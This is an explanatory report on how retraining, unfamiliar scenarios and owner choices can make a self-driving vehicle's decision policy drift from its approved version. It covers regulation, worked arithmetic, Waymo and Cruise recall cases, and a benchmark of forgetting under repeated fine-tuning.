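# How retraining, new scenarios and owners' wishes can move a self-driving vehicle away from its approved behaviour

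## What is approved, and what counts as drift

A self-driving vehicle can steer, accelerate, brake and respond to traffic without a human driver, at least under stated conditions. Engineers and regulators call the hardware and software that do this an automated driving system, or ADS. Before such a vehicle goes on sale, its manufacturer gathers evidence that the ADS drives safely, and in Europe and many other countries an authority has to accept that evidence. The evidence applies to one version of the software with particular settings. But cars stay in use for years, and in that time the manufacturer may retrain the software, the car may meet weather that no test covered, and its owner may want it to drive differently.

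Behaviour drift is a change in what the vehicle would do in the same situation, compared with the version on which the manufacturer gathered its evidence. A car that brakes hard more often in January than in July may not have drifted, because it may have faced different situations in those months.

### The system and the conditions it is built for

The new United Nations rules define an automated driving system (ADS) as "the collective hardware and software capable of continuously performing the entire Dynamic Driving ...", according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a vendor's guide to the rules. That task covers moment-to-moment perception, decisions, planning and control, but not the choice of destination or route. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard behind the numbered levels of automation,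 also counts systems at Levels 3 to 5 as ADS because they perform the complete task. Some of these systems still need a person in the car to take over on request.

A driver-assistance system does less than an ADS. It steers and brakes while a human driver supervises and stays responsible. The UN rules do not cover such systems, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* noted. The difference matters most when something unexpected happens, which an ADS has to handle itself but a driver-assistance system leaves to the human.

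Drift mainly concerns one part of the ADS, the decision policy, which turns what the vehicle perceives into a manoeuvre. Engineers can write this policy by hand, but often it is a neural network trained on examples of driving. Some companies train one model to cover the whole path from sensor data to driving, an approach known as end-to-end. Wayve's system, the case study in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), uses this approach. In an end-to-end system, it is harder to retrain one function and be sure the others haven't changed, because there is no clear boundary between them.

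Every ADS also has an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather, speeds and times of day, in which its makers intend it to drive itself. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) argue in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* that nobody can describe this domain completely. Even on a motorway, a car may meet a cyclist who isn't allowed to be there. Within the stated domain, there are also far too many combinations of weather, road users and vehicle behaviour to test. Marko and colleagues call the untested ones "unknown scenarios", and some of them will happen.

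### Evidence and permission

A manufacturer can't test every situation, so it has to argue from what it did test. It usually does this with a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. A claim such as "the car stops for pedestrians at night" might rest on simulations, track tests and supervised road trials, and on reasons to think these resemble the streets where the car will drive. According to a meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, Japan's representative explained that the draft UN rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after sale than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

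When the software changes, a manufacturer can rerun a fixed test, but a safety case requires someone to work out which claims the change affected and which evidence no longer supports them. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* makes this work, called change impact analysis, a standing part of maintenance after sale.

Who checks the evidence depends on the country. Under type approval, an authority must approve a vehicle design before vehicles built to it can be sold. The European Union requires this for all new vehicles, and under a 1958 UN treaty other countries recognise approvals based on shared UN regulations, as the European Commission (2025) explains in a legislative proposal. A manufacturer can therefore sell in many markets with one approval.

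The United States has no type approval. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply with the federal safety standards, under rules set out in *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2026), a handbook from NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency. They must exercise "reasonable care" when certifying, and a violation can cost up to $27,168. NHTSA tests some vehicles for compliance, and manufacturers must also keep their products free of safety defects. But a vehicle can go on sale without any federal official examining the evidence on how its software drives.

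The UN rules try to serve both systems. The UN forum that sets vehicle standards adopted them in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). AUTOCRYPT explains that the technical requirements come in two legal forms. One is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries write into their own law and can pair with either self-certification or type approval. The other is UN Regulation No. 185, which provides for type approval with mutual recognition. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still describes it as a draft and gives the treaty's parties six months to object. It fails only if more than a fifth of them object.

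Under either system, the starting point is the exact software and settings on which the manufacturer gathered its safety evidence. We call this the approved version, even for American vehicles, although in the United States the manufacturer vouches for the car and no authority approves it.

*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) points out that conventional certification often determines only where and for what purpose a system may operate, and treats its design as fixed. That assumption can fail when a system learns. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) separates changes to the system, such as retraining, from changes around it, such as a new city or season, and an exact definition of drift needs to do the same.

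### Policy and exposure

Let *s* stand for a situation the vehicle can meet and *a* for something it can do there, such as braking hard. Write π_t(a|s) for the probability that the policy in use at time *t* does *a* in situation *s*, and d_t(s) for the share of situation *s* among everything the vehicle meets at that time. How often the vehicle does *a* overall is then

P_t(a) = Σ_s π_t(a|s) d_t(s)

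The overall rate of hard braking, P_t(a), is the rate in each situation, weighted by how common that situation is and added up. Counting hard braking across a fleet measures only P_t(a), which can change because the policy π_t changed or because the mix of situations d_t changed. Only a change in π_t is drift; a change in d_t is a change of exposure, in which the same policy drives on a different mix of roads and weather.

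Suppose a car brakes hard on 1% of its town trips and on 5% of its trips in snow. In autumn it makes only town trips, so the observed rate is 1%. In winter, snow trips rise from none to 20% of the total, and the rate becomes

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%

The first car now brakes hard nearly twice as often, but its policy has not changed, so none of the increase is drift. A second car never drives in snow, but its retrained software brakes hard on 1.8% of town trips, up from 1%. Its overall rate is also 1.8%, and drift accounts for the whole increase.

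Some algebra splits any observed change into the two parts, with 0 marking the approved version and its original conditions and 1 marking the present:

P_1(a) − P_0(a) = Σ_s [π_1(a|s) − π_0(a|s)] d_1(s) + Σ_s π_0(a|s) [d_1(s) − d_0(s)]

The first sum is the contribution of drift, and the second is the contribution of exposure. For the first car, drift contributes nothing and exposure contributes the full 0.8 percentage points.

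The two sums can also cancel out. If the manufacturer retrains the first car so that it brakes hard on only 1% of snow trips, the winter rate falls back to the autumn rate of 1%. Someone watching only the total would miss that the car now behaves quite differently in snow. Checking for a change in policy therefore requires comparing the car's behaviour situation by situation.

Statisticians use decompositions of the same form. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) divides a change in a model's average error into a part due to new inputs and a part due to a new relation between inputs and outcomes. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) does something similar for a model that predicts employment, trained on data from West Virginia and then applied in Maryland. In both papers, the model stays the same while the data changes. Machine-learning researchers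 often call the resulting loss of accuracy "drift", but it is not drift under the definition used for vehicles here, because the policy has not changed.

### Rerunning the approved version

The manufacturer can separate the two causes by holding the situations fixed and changing only the software. It feeds sensor recordings from recent trips to an archived copy of the approved version and to the version now in the car, then compares the manoeuvres that each selects. If both versions brake hard on 5% of the snow recordings, the winter increase comes from exposure. If the archived version brakes hard on 1% and the current version on 5%, the policy has drifted.

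*TRACE* (2026) sets out a general statistical version of this comparison, in which an old and a new model face one fixed distribution of data. It starts from a warning: a model retrained on shifted data can change unpredictably on the original data, even where the correct answers have stayed the same. (Forgetting of earlier skills is one way this happens.)

The manufacturer must keep the approved version in a form that still runs, along with its settings, because old trip logs cannot replace the rerun. The autumn logs contain no snow, so they don't show how the approved version would have behaved in it, and the decomposition above requires that measurement.

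Replaying a recording is a good way to find where two versions first disagree, but not a reliable way to see what follows, because the recorded traffic does not react. Once one version brakes where the recorded car drove on, the rest of the recording no longer matches the traffic that version would have faced. Studying the consequences requires a simulation in which the other road users respond. If the policy has an element of chance, each version also needs to be run more than once, because two single runs may differ by luck.

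### Faults, updates and improvements

Drift is easy to confuse with a malfunction. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) describes two safety standards for road vehicles. ISO 26262 deals with faults in components, while ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise from shortcomings in the design even though nothing has broken, such as a sensor's limited range or a neural network's misreading of an unusual scene. ISO 21448 calls the circumstances that reveal such a shortcoming "triggering conditions".

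Drift requires a policy that differs from the approved one, and it can occur with every component in working order. If the policy selects braking and the brakes fail, the car has a hardware fault, not drift. If unchanged software loses the lane markings in its first snowfall, that isn't drift either, because the approved version already had the weakness. Replaying recorded situations through the archived and current versions can miss a hardware fault. A misaligned camera, for example, spoils the recording itself, so the two versions will agree and may both be wrong. Their agreement rules out drift in the situations replayed, but it does not show that the car is working properly.

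A software change is an approved update when the manufacturer has gathered evidence for the new version and, where type approval applies, the authority has accepted it. That version then becomes the reference for later comparisons. The same software, sent to the same cars without that evidence, would be drift. Because the reference changes with each approved update, many small updates can move a vehicle far from its first approved version while each comparison with the latest reference shows very little change.

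Drift does not have to be bad, either. If hard braking in snow falls from 5% to 1%, the car may have learned to slow down earlier, or it may have stopped reacting to pedestrians. We cannot tell which from the rate alone. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025), which is about testing updated systems against their originals, treats this as a basic difficulty, because it is usually impossible to write down an exact standard of correct behaviour for tasks as complex as driving. A definition of drift that required harm would therefore be hard to apply. Regulators do care about harm, though. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises an SAE proposal under which a deviation would count as an unreasonable risk only after considering how often it occurs and how severe it is within the declared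 operational design domain.

Harmless drift is still worth tracking because it makes the evidence used to approve the vehicle a less reliable guide to how the vehicle behaves now. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers robots as well as vehicles, states, "A deployment claim can lapse without an obvious failure."

Suppose the approved version completes 300,000 independent town trips without a serious failure. By a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trips), this rules out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 1 in 100,000. If it then snows and the software is unchanged, that limit still holds for comparable town trips, and the manufacturer needs new evidence only about snow. If the manufacturer retrains the software instead, the 300,000 trips came from a policy the vehicle no longer uses. Strictly, they no longer establish the limit even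 for town trips, unless someone can show that the retraining did not change town driving.

Even in the easier case, it is an open question how much old trips should still count as evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* examines a vehicle that stays in one city while the seasons change. An assessor may have good reason to believe that the new conditions are no more dangerous per scenario than the old ones, but existing frameworks do not specify how much weight to give that belief alongside new data. Burton and McDermid add that society's view of how much risk is tolerable can change while the car and the roads stay the same, a source of decay that the formula omits.

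### Five cases

Five cases, labelled A to E, show how the definition works.

| Case | What happens | What changes | Drift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unchanged software meets snow for the first time | The mix of situations | No, a change of exposure |
| B | The manufacturer retrains on snow recordings and updates every car | The policy, across the fleet | Yes, until the new version has its own evidence and any approval it needs |
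| C | One car learns its owner's steep driveway | The policy, in one car | Yes |
| D | The owner selects a faster driving profile | A setting | Only if the safety evidence did not cover that profile |
| E | The owner installs third-party driving software | The whole policy | Yes |

Case A can be the most dangerous of the five cases without involving any drift. In *Understanding and controlling deviations from required behaviour*, Gadd names a mismatch between training data and the real world, and gaps in the training scenarios, as causes of unwanted behaviour. Both can occur without any change to the software. If the operational design domain excludes snow, the ADS should not be driving itself there. If it includes snow that nobody tested, the safety case was incomplete from the start.

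In case B, the policy and the exposure change together because the update arrives during the winter that prompted it. A fall in hard braking after the update could reflect better software or a thaw, and distinguishing between them requires a rerun. Any mistake in the update also reaches every car at once.

Case C may be as trivial as it looks. The car could store a map of the driveway and leave its neural network alone, or it could adjust the network itself. Both count as drift, because either way the car now does something on that slope that the approved version would not have done. The stored map is unlikely to matter anywhere else, but an adjusted network might behave differently on every steep road. The manufacturer may have tested the learning function before sale, but that does not test what each car later learns, and each car in the fleet ends up with its own policy.

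Whether Case D counts as drift depends on what the manufacturer tested. An approved version includes its settings, so an owner who switches between the calm and fast profiles stays within it if the evidence covered both. The car drives faster, but the safety case already describes that behaviour. Switching to the fast profile takes the car outside the evidence if the manufacturer added that profile after approval, or tested it only on dry motorways and the owner uses it elsewhere.

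In case E, the approved policy no longer controls the vehicle. The new software may be worse or better than the old, but the manufacturer's evidence cannot show which, because none of it concerns the new software.

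## Sudden exposure to new scenarios

A decision policy produces a manoeuvre in every scene the car meets, whether or not anybody tested that scene. Unless engineers have added a check for unfamiliar input, a neural network computes an output from any camera image of the right size, whether the road is flooded or dry. So when a car with unchanged software first drives in snow, as in Case A, its response was already part of the approved version, though nobody had seen it.

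### From a strange scene to an untested manoeuvre

Problems can start with perception. Gadd describes how lens flare or dirt on a lens can corrupt a camera image, how vegetation that fills the view can disrupt the car's estimate of its own position, and how other vehicles can hide the kerb that a laser-based system uses to locate the car on the road. None of these conditions is unusual, and a car may meet several at once.

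A self-driving vehicle can also misjudge an object that looks almost familiar. In March 2023 a robotaxi run by the company Cruise hit the back of an articulated bus. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Cruise blamed a model that had used the dimensions of a normal bus to estimate where this one ended. The car's lidar, which measures distance with laser light, had detected the bus correctly, but the software rejected its data.

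Even when perception works, the planner may extend a habit from its training data to a place where the habit no longer fits. Suppose the drivers in that data slowed by 1 mph for every centimetre of standing water, and never met more than 10 cm. On a 40 mph road with 30 cm of water, a planner that continues the same line will drive into the flood at 10 mph, when it ought to stop. (A real network need not extrapolate so neatly, which makes its behaviour harder to predict.)

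Something similar happened on 20 April 2026 to an empty car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The filing does not explain why the planner did not stop the car.

One odd manoeuvre can put a car in a position that its training data hardly cover. In June 2022, another Cruise car began a left turn on a workable path, then braked halfway and stopped in the intersection. According to IEEE Spectrum, its software had predicted that an oncoming Prius would turn, although the Prius was going too fast to turn. The Prius drove straight and hit the Cruise car, injuring passengers in both cars. Competent drivers seldom stop across an oncoming lane, so recordings of their driving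 contain few examples of how to get out of that position.

Some arithmetic shows how quickly such errors can build up. Suppose a policy chooses badly once in 1,000 decisions in familiar scenes, and a drive takes 100 decisions. If the car recovers at once from every mistake, it makes 0.1 bad decisions per drive on average. Now suppose instead that the first mistake takes it into unfamiliar scenes, where every later decision is bad as well. With ε for the error rate and T for the number of decisions, the expected number of bad decisions is

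Σ_{t=1}^{T} [1 − (1 − ε)^t] ≈ εT²/2

For this drive the sum is about 4.9, nearly fifty times as many. Doubling the drive's length doubles the first figure and nearly quadruples the second. This is a worst case, since engineers can train a policy to recover from mistakes or have the car stop safely.

None of this is drift, because the policy stays the same throughout.

### Closed freeway lanes

The best-documented case from 2026 is that of Waymo's cars entering freeway construction zones. Waymo launched its freeway service in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes meant to improve the cars' awareness of closures. On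 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

These details come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 driving systems. In the report, Waymo gave two causes, which could occur together. The system might fail to recognise the construction zone, or it might put too much weight on avoiding another freeway hazard. The first is a perception failure and the second a planning failure, but a car that drives on at speed looks much the same from outside in either case.

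Waymo's new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. The company also made it easier for remote staff to help. It began the update on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June.

Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries according to Waymo. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department cited repeated entries into construction zones despite earlier corrective action. Waymo then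 stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles. It was still working on a software remedy at the end of November.

The spring incidents seem to have come from a weakness that was there all along. The first recall covers systems produced from March 2022 to May 2026 and does not tie the fault to any particular software release. The autumn incidents are harder to classify, because the June update had changed the policy. Replaying the autumn recordings through the spring software would show whether the update had left the old weakness in place or introduced a new one.

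### A city without traffic lights

Many automated driving systems stop when they cannot make sense of a scene. That limits the danger to the people inside, but a stopped car can block a road. IEEE Spectrum describes a large traffic jam involving 20 Cruise vehicles that had lost their connection to the company's remote operations centre.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, Fortune (2025) reported. Some Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking. Others stopped in the middle of intersections, and drivers had to swerve around them.

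Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the software in these cars already treated a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that the cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation before it crosses. So many lights were out at once that the requests piled up, and some answers came late.

Suppose remote staff can answer 100 requests a minute and normally receive 20. If a power cut raises the number to 120, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and the next car to send one will wait in the road for six minutes. The streets fill up even though every car has followed the approved policy at every junction. A test with one car at one unlit traffic light would not reveal this problem.

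It is unclear how often the cars failed, because Waymo published the number of crossings but not the number of stalled cars. The company paused its service, had the cars pull over and returned them to their depots in waves. It then began revising the confirmation procedure and sending the whole fleet information about regional power cuts, so that cars would cross dark junctions more decisively. This response to a new situation changed the cars' behaviour, since a car may now cross a junction where it used to wait.

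### How a new scene changes the policy

A change to a trained policy usually begins with a recording. A fleet collects far more data than people can review, so software has to do most of the filtering. In 2020, Marko and colleagues treated finding the relevant part as an unsolved engineering problem. The filter determines what the next version can learn. If it saves only hard braking and sharp swerves, it will miss a car that drives smoothly between two cones into a closed lane.

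A reviewer then has to label the recording with what the car should have recognised or done. If the reviewer wrongly marks the gap between the cones as an open lane, that mistake will carry over into the next version.

Engineers then train the network on the new examples, usually together with old ones. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the desired manoeuvre becomes more likely in the recorded scene. Because the same weights also affect its output in other scenes, a network that learns to avoid coned-off freeway lanes may start to hesitate at cones around a delivery van. Marko and colleagues warn that a fix can have side effects on functions that engineers have already proven, and they argue for some form of recertification.

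Waymo's trouble with school buses is an example of a software update causing a side effect on real roads. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. This is routine for a robotaxi on school days, but the software had changed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its system already had features to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. After that, the system could conclude that a robotaxi waiting for a school bus was blocking it. The robotaxi then drove on while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

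In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and passed a bus. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed software that no longer prioritised clearing the way over waiting for the bus, and in December it filed a recall covering 3,067 systems. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

According to the filing, the behaviour appeared only with the August release. Waymo does not say in the filing whether it had retrained a network or rewritten code, but either would have changed the policy. The result could be called drift or a faulty approved update, depending on what evidence Waymo had gathered for the August version. The filing does not describe any such evidence.

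The November update did not end the problem. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defect investigations office, wrote to Waymo about an Austin school district letter listing 19 incidents. According to The Robot Report, five came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would fix the fault. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that most of the incidents under examination had happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026.

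### Memory, maps and context

A car can also change its behaviour while every weight in its network stays the same. We can write the manoeuvre *a* as

a = f_θ(o, m)

where *o* is the current sensor input, θ stands for the weights, and *m* is everything else the policy uses. That may include a map, a record of what the car detected earlier, or a message from the operator. Retraining changes θ. A different *m* can change the manoeuvre too, even when the sensor input is identical.

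A self-driving car needs to remember some things for only a few seconds. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* reports that on 8 May 2026 a Waymo car stopped at an intersection because a police officer signalled it to. Something then blocked the car's view of the officer, and a collision followed. A human driver knows that the officer's order still applies when a passing truck blocks the view. Waymo completed an update for this fault on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

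This kind of short-term memory is part of the approved version. An archived copy that receives the same sequence of images will build the same memory and lose it when the trip ends.

Memory that outlasts the trip can cause drift, as the stored driveway map in Case C would. A driving model that looks up similar past scenes before it selects a manoeuvre can also drift, because each scene it stores may affect a later choice. An inspector who compares only the weights will find no change. The manufacturer therefore has to archive the memory's contents as well as the software, and use both in a rerun.

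Waymo's real-world examples are simpler, because the operator sends the information to the whole fleet and the cars do not learn it from their own past trips. Two examples are the information about power cuts and Waymo's response to the flood of April 2026. Waymo told NHTSA that, on the day of the flood, it used weather-related controls and map changes to keep all 3,791 affected systems away from fast roads with a raised risk of flooding.

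That measure mainly reduced the cars' exposure to flooded lanes. Waymo did not claim that a car that reached one anyway would now stop. The company was still developing the final remedy.

A remote worker's answer is another input that can change the manoeuvre. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, describes a case in Austin. On 12 January 2026, after the school-bus update, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. A rerun of the software would reproduce Waymo's violation only if it included the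 agent's wrong answer. Retraining the driving network might not prevent another violation, because the car had stopped correctly before the agent answered.

### Does more driving make a vehicle safer?

If the policy stays fixed, more driving does not improve it. A larger fleet will have more crashes even if each mile is as safe as before. The Los Angeles Times reported that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, while the crash rate per million miles fell. The falling rate does not prove that the cars learned from exposure, because the mix of roads may also have changed.

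More driving gives the manufacturer a better chance of finding rare scenes. Waymo reports more than 200 million fully autonomous miles. Over that distance, a scene that occurs once in 10 million miles should have turned up about 20 times, but a scene that occurs once in a billion miles has only about an 18% chance of having turned up at all. Both figures assume that the miles resemble those on which the scene occurs. City driving, for example, will not show how a car handles a closed freeway lane.

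Somebody also has to notice the failure. Waymo found its first school-bus case by monitoring its own fleet. The bus in the January incident had stop-arm cameras, which record passing vehicles, so there was also evidence from outside the company. When a car enters an empty construction zone at night, the only record may be the car's own.

The repair then has to work in new versions of the scene as well as the last one. Waymo's changes in April did not prevent the May freeway incidents, and its cars entered closed freeway lanes again in the autumn, after the June software was introduced. The company had more recordings after each round, but California still judged its freeway driving an "imminent hazard". The repair for school buses may have worked better. The cars have received no citations for failing to wait since March 2026, although a violation that nobody sees does not lead to a citation.

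Self-driving cars can have a good overall record despite failures like these. Waymo claims that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure that Rivers repeats. Closed lanes and stopped school buses make up so few miles that the cars could handle them badly and still do well on average.

More driving makes a vehicle safer when it exposes a weakness that the manufacturer detects and repairs without causing a new fault. The August 2025 release shows that a repair can cause a new fault even at a company with an enormous amount of driving data.

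## Training in new skills and the loss of old ones

A manufacturer can teach a driving network a new skill by adding new recordings to the old training data and training again from scratch, or by training the existing network further on the new recordings, which is called fine-tuning. *Operational Adaptation of DNN Classifiers using Elastic Weight Consolidation* (Ghobrial, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) describes training from scratch as the best guarantee that old skills survive, but it can take days. Fine-tuning is much faster, but it can damage skills unrelated to the new recordings.

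Manufacturers may want to fine-tune often. In *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2025) propose building one general driving model and fine-tuning it first for each country and then for each type of vehicle. Traffic laws and pedestrians' habits differ between countries, and training a separate model from scratch for every combination of country and vehicle would cost too much. Ten countries and five vehicle types could produce fifty versions of the software, and each version might lose different skills.

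### Why one lesson affects another

Training changes a network's weights in small steps. Ghobrial and colleagues give the standard rule:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η ∂L/∂θ

As before, θ stands for the weights. L is the loss, which grows as the network's output on the training examples gets further from the desired output. The derivative gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the rule moves the weights the opposite way. The step size η, or learning rate, determines how far they move.

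L covers only the examples in the current training set. If those examples all show cars merging, the rule does not account for how the car follows a lorry on an open motorway, even though the two manoeuvres share weights.

Machine-learning researchers call a severe loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting. In *Continual Learning for Real-World Autonomous Systems*, Shaheen, Hanif and colleagues (2021) describe the underlying trade-off between plasticity, the ability to learn something new, and stability, the ability to keep what has already been learned. Preventing any change to a network would stop it from forgetting, but would also stop it from learning.

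### A shrinking following gap

Suppose a policy has a single parameter, *g*, the gap in seconds that the car leaves behind the vehicle in front. In the approved version *g* is 2.0 s. The manufacturer then fine-tunes the policy on recordings of merging in dense traffic, where good drivers left 1.0 s. With the squared loss (g − 1.0)² and a step size of 0.1, each update is

g_new = g − 0.1 × 2(g − 1.0)

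The first update shortens the gap from 2.0 s to 1.8 s, and the next four shorten it to 1.64, 1.51, 1.41 and about 1.33 s. At 108 km/h, the car now follows at 40 metres instead of 60. Nothing in the recordings supported following more closely on an open motorway, but the policy uses the same gap in both situations.

A smaller step size slows the loss of old skills and the learning of new ones equally. With a step size of 0.01, the gap is still 1.90 s after five updates, which protects motorway driving but leaves the car almost as hesitant at merges as before. In tests on images of handwritten digits, Ghobrial and colleagues found no step size that solved this problem.

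Another remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples of the old situation into the new training. Suppose the manufacturer replays the motorway case at a quarter of the weight of the merging case. The loss becomes

(g − 1.0)² + 0.25(g − 2.0)²

and training settles where this is smallest, at g = 1.2 s. Without replay, the gap would eventually have fallen to 1.0 s, so replay has saved only 0.2 s. Equal weights would give 1.5 s. To keep the gap at 1.9 s, the manufacturer would have to give the old case nine times the weight of the new one, and the car would then leave 1.9 s at merges too. No weighting satisfies both cases, because one number cannot be 1.0 and 2.0 at once.

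A policy that can distinguish the two situations can use the right gap in both. If the gap is b + c·m, where *m* is 1 at a merge and 0 elsewhere, then b = 2.0 and c = −1.0 give the right gap in each situation. Training that starts from b = 2.0 and c = 0 will reach those values if it runs long enough and includes replay at any positive weight.

Even this better policy forgets without replay. Each merging example pushes *b* and *c* down by the same amount, so training stops at b = 1.5 and c = −0.5. The car now leaves the desired 1.0 s at merges, but only 1.5 s on the motorway. The policy could have kept the old motorway gap, but nothing in the training data rewarded that.

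### Protecting old skills

Replay depends on which old examples the manufacturer has stored. If they are all of motorway driving, replay won't protect the car's behaviour at school crossings. Shaheen and colleagues also note that storing many examples takes a lot of space.

Elastic weight consolidation, the method that Ghobrial and colleagues tested, estimates which weights matter most to the old skills and then penalises changes to them. Once it has made that estimate, it needs no stored examples. In the one-parameter example, a penalty of 0.25(g − 2.0)² would give the same compromise of 1.2 s as replay. According to Shaheen and colleagues, the drawback is that after several rounds of training, the penalties restrict so many weights that the network has little capacity left to learn.

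Engineers can also leave the original weights unchanged and train small additional layers, known as adapters. In the example, this means fixing *b* at 2.0 and training only *c*, which leaves the motorway gap unchanged because *m* is exactly zero away from merges. A real adapter has no term like *m* to turn it off, and its output can affect the car's manoeuvre in any scene. The car's behaviour can therefore change even when the manufacturer freezes the original network.

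In *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose something like the missing switch. They study driving models built on vision-language models, which have learned general knowledge from images and text, and warn that fine-tuning on driving data erodes that knowledge. Their method uses cues in each scene to choose between different "knowledge experts" and does not change the underlying model's weights. They report less forgetting on a benchmark drawn from 180,000 scenes. The system must still recognise the scene correctly. In the example above, a car that mistook open motorway for a merge would leave a gap of 1.0 s at full speed.

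### Seven rounds of retraining

In *Continual Drive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured how repeated fine-tuning affects driving. Their benchmark, ContinualDrive, starts with a planner that represents the version already on the road, fine-tunes it on one group of scenarios after another, and compares the result with the original. They did all of this offline, using recorded data and simulation.

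The researchers used two neural network planners, PlanTF, with about 2 million parameters, and Diffusion Planner, with about 6 million. Both take a map, a route and the positions of nearby road users, and produce a path for the car. Neither processes camera images, so the benchmark does not test perception.

The training data came from nuPlan, a public collection of real driving logs. Li and colleagues divided 413,939 samples into seven groups, including following a lead vehicle, waiting for a pedestrian and standing still in traffic. They used an eighth group, high-speed driving, only for testing.

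They compared four training methods:

- Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the planner.
- Adapter training changes only small added layers, which hold about 1% of the parameters.
- Adapter training with replay also stores 512 samples from each finished group and mixes them into later training at a weight of 0.25.
- Adapter training with gradient projection removes the part of each training step that would most disturb the network's response to earlier groups.

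Li and colleagues trained each planner with each method three times. Two runs used the same group order with different random seeds, and the third reversed the order. These 24 runs form the core suite. Li and colleagues also tried a third order in eight further runs.

In the closed-loop test, each planner drove through 64 simulated 20-second scenarios, 56 of them from the seven trained groups. A planner passed a scenario if it caused no collision, stayed on the road, kept to the correct direction and made at least modest progress. The simulator also produced a driving score between 0 and 1.

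Li and colleagues then counted negative flips, which are scenarios that the starting version passed and the updated version failed. The table shows the results after all seven rounds for the main run, in which other vehicles followed their recorded paths.

| Planner and training method | Driving score | Passes lost | Passes gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF, starting version (passes 32 of 56) | 0.528 | – | – |
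| Full fine-tuning | 0.258 | 19 | 4 |
| Adapters | 0.378 | 12 | 4 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.454 | 9 | 5 |
| Adapters with gradient projection | 0.406 | 9 | 3 |
| Diffusion Planner, starting version (passes 48 of 56) | 0.823 | – | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.538 | 14 | 3 |
| Adapters | 0.318 | 28 | 2 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.828 | 1 | 2 |
| Adapters with gradient projection | 0.832 | 1 | 3 |

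After full fine-tuning, PlanTF failed more than half of the scenarios it used to pass. Diffusion Planner did even worse with adapters, although more than 99% of its original network stayed frozen. Adding replay reduced the number of previously passed scenarios it failed from 28 to one.

Some changes in a scenario's outcome are due to chance. When Li and colleagues trained PlanTF twice by the same method with different random seeds, the outcomes differed on between 4 and 13 of the 56 scenarios. A single lost scenario therefore means little, but 19 or 28 lost scenarios are hard to attribute to chance.

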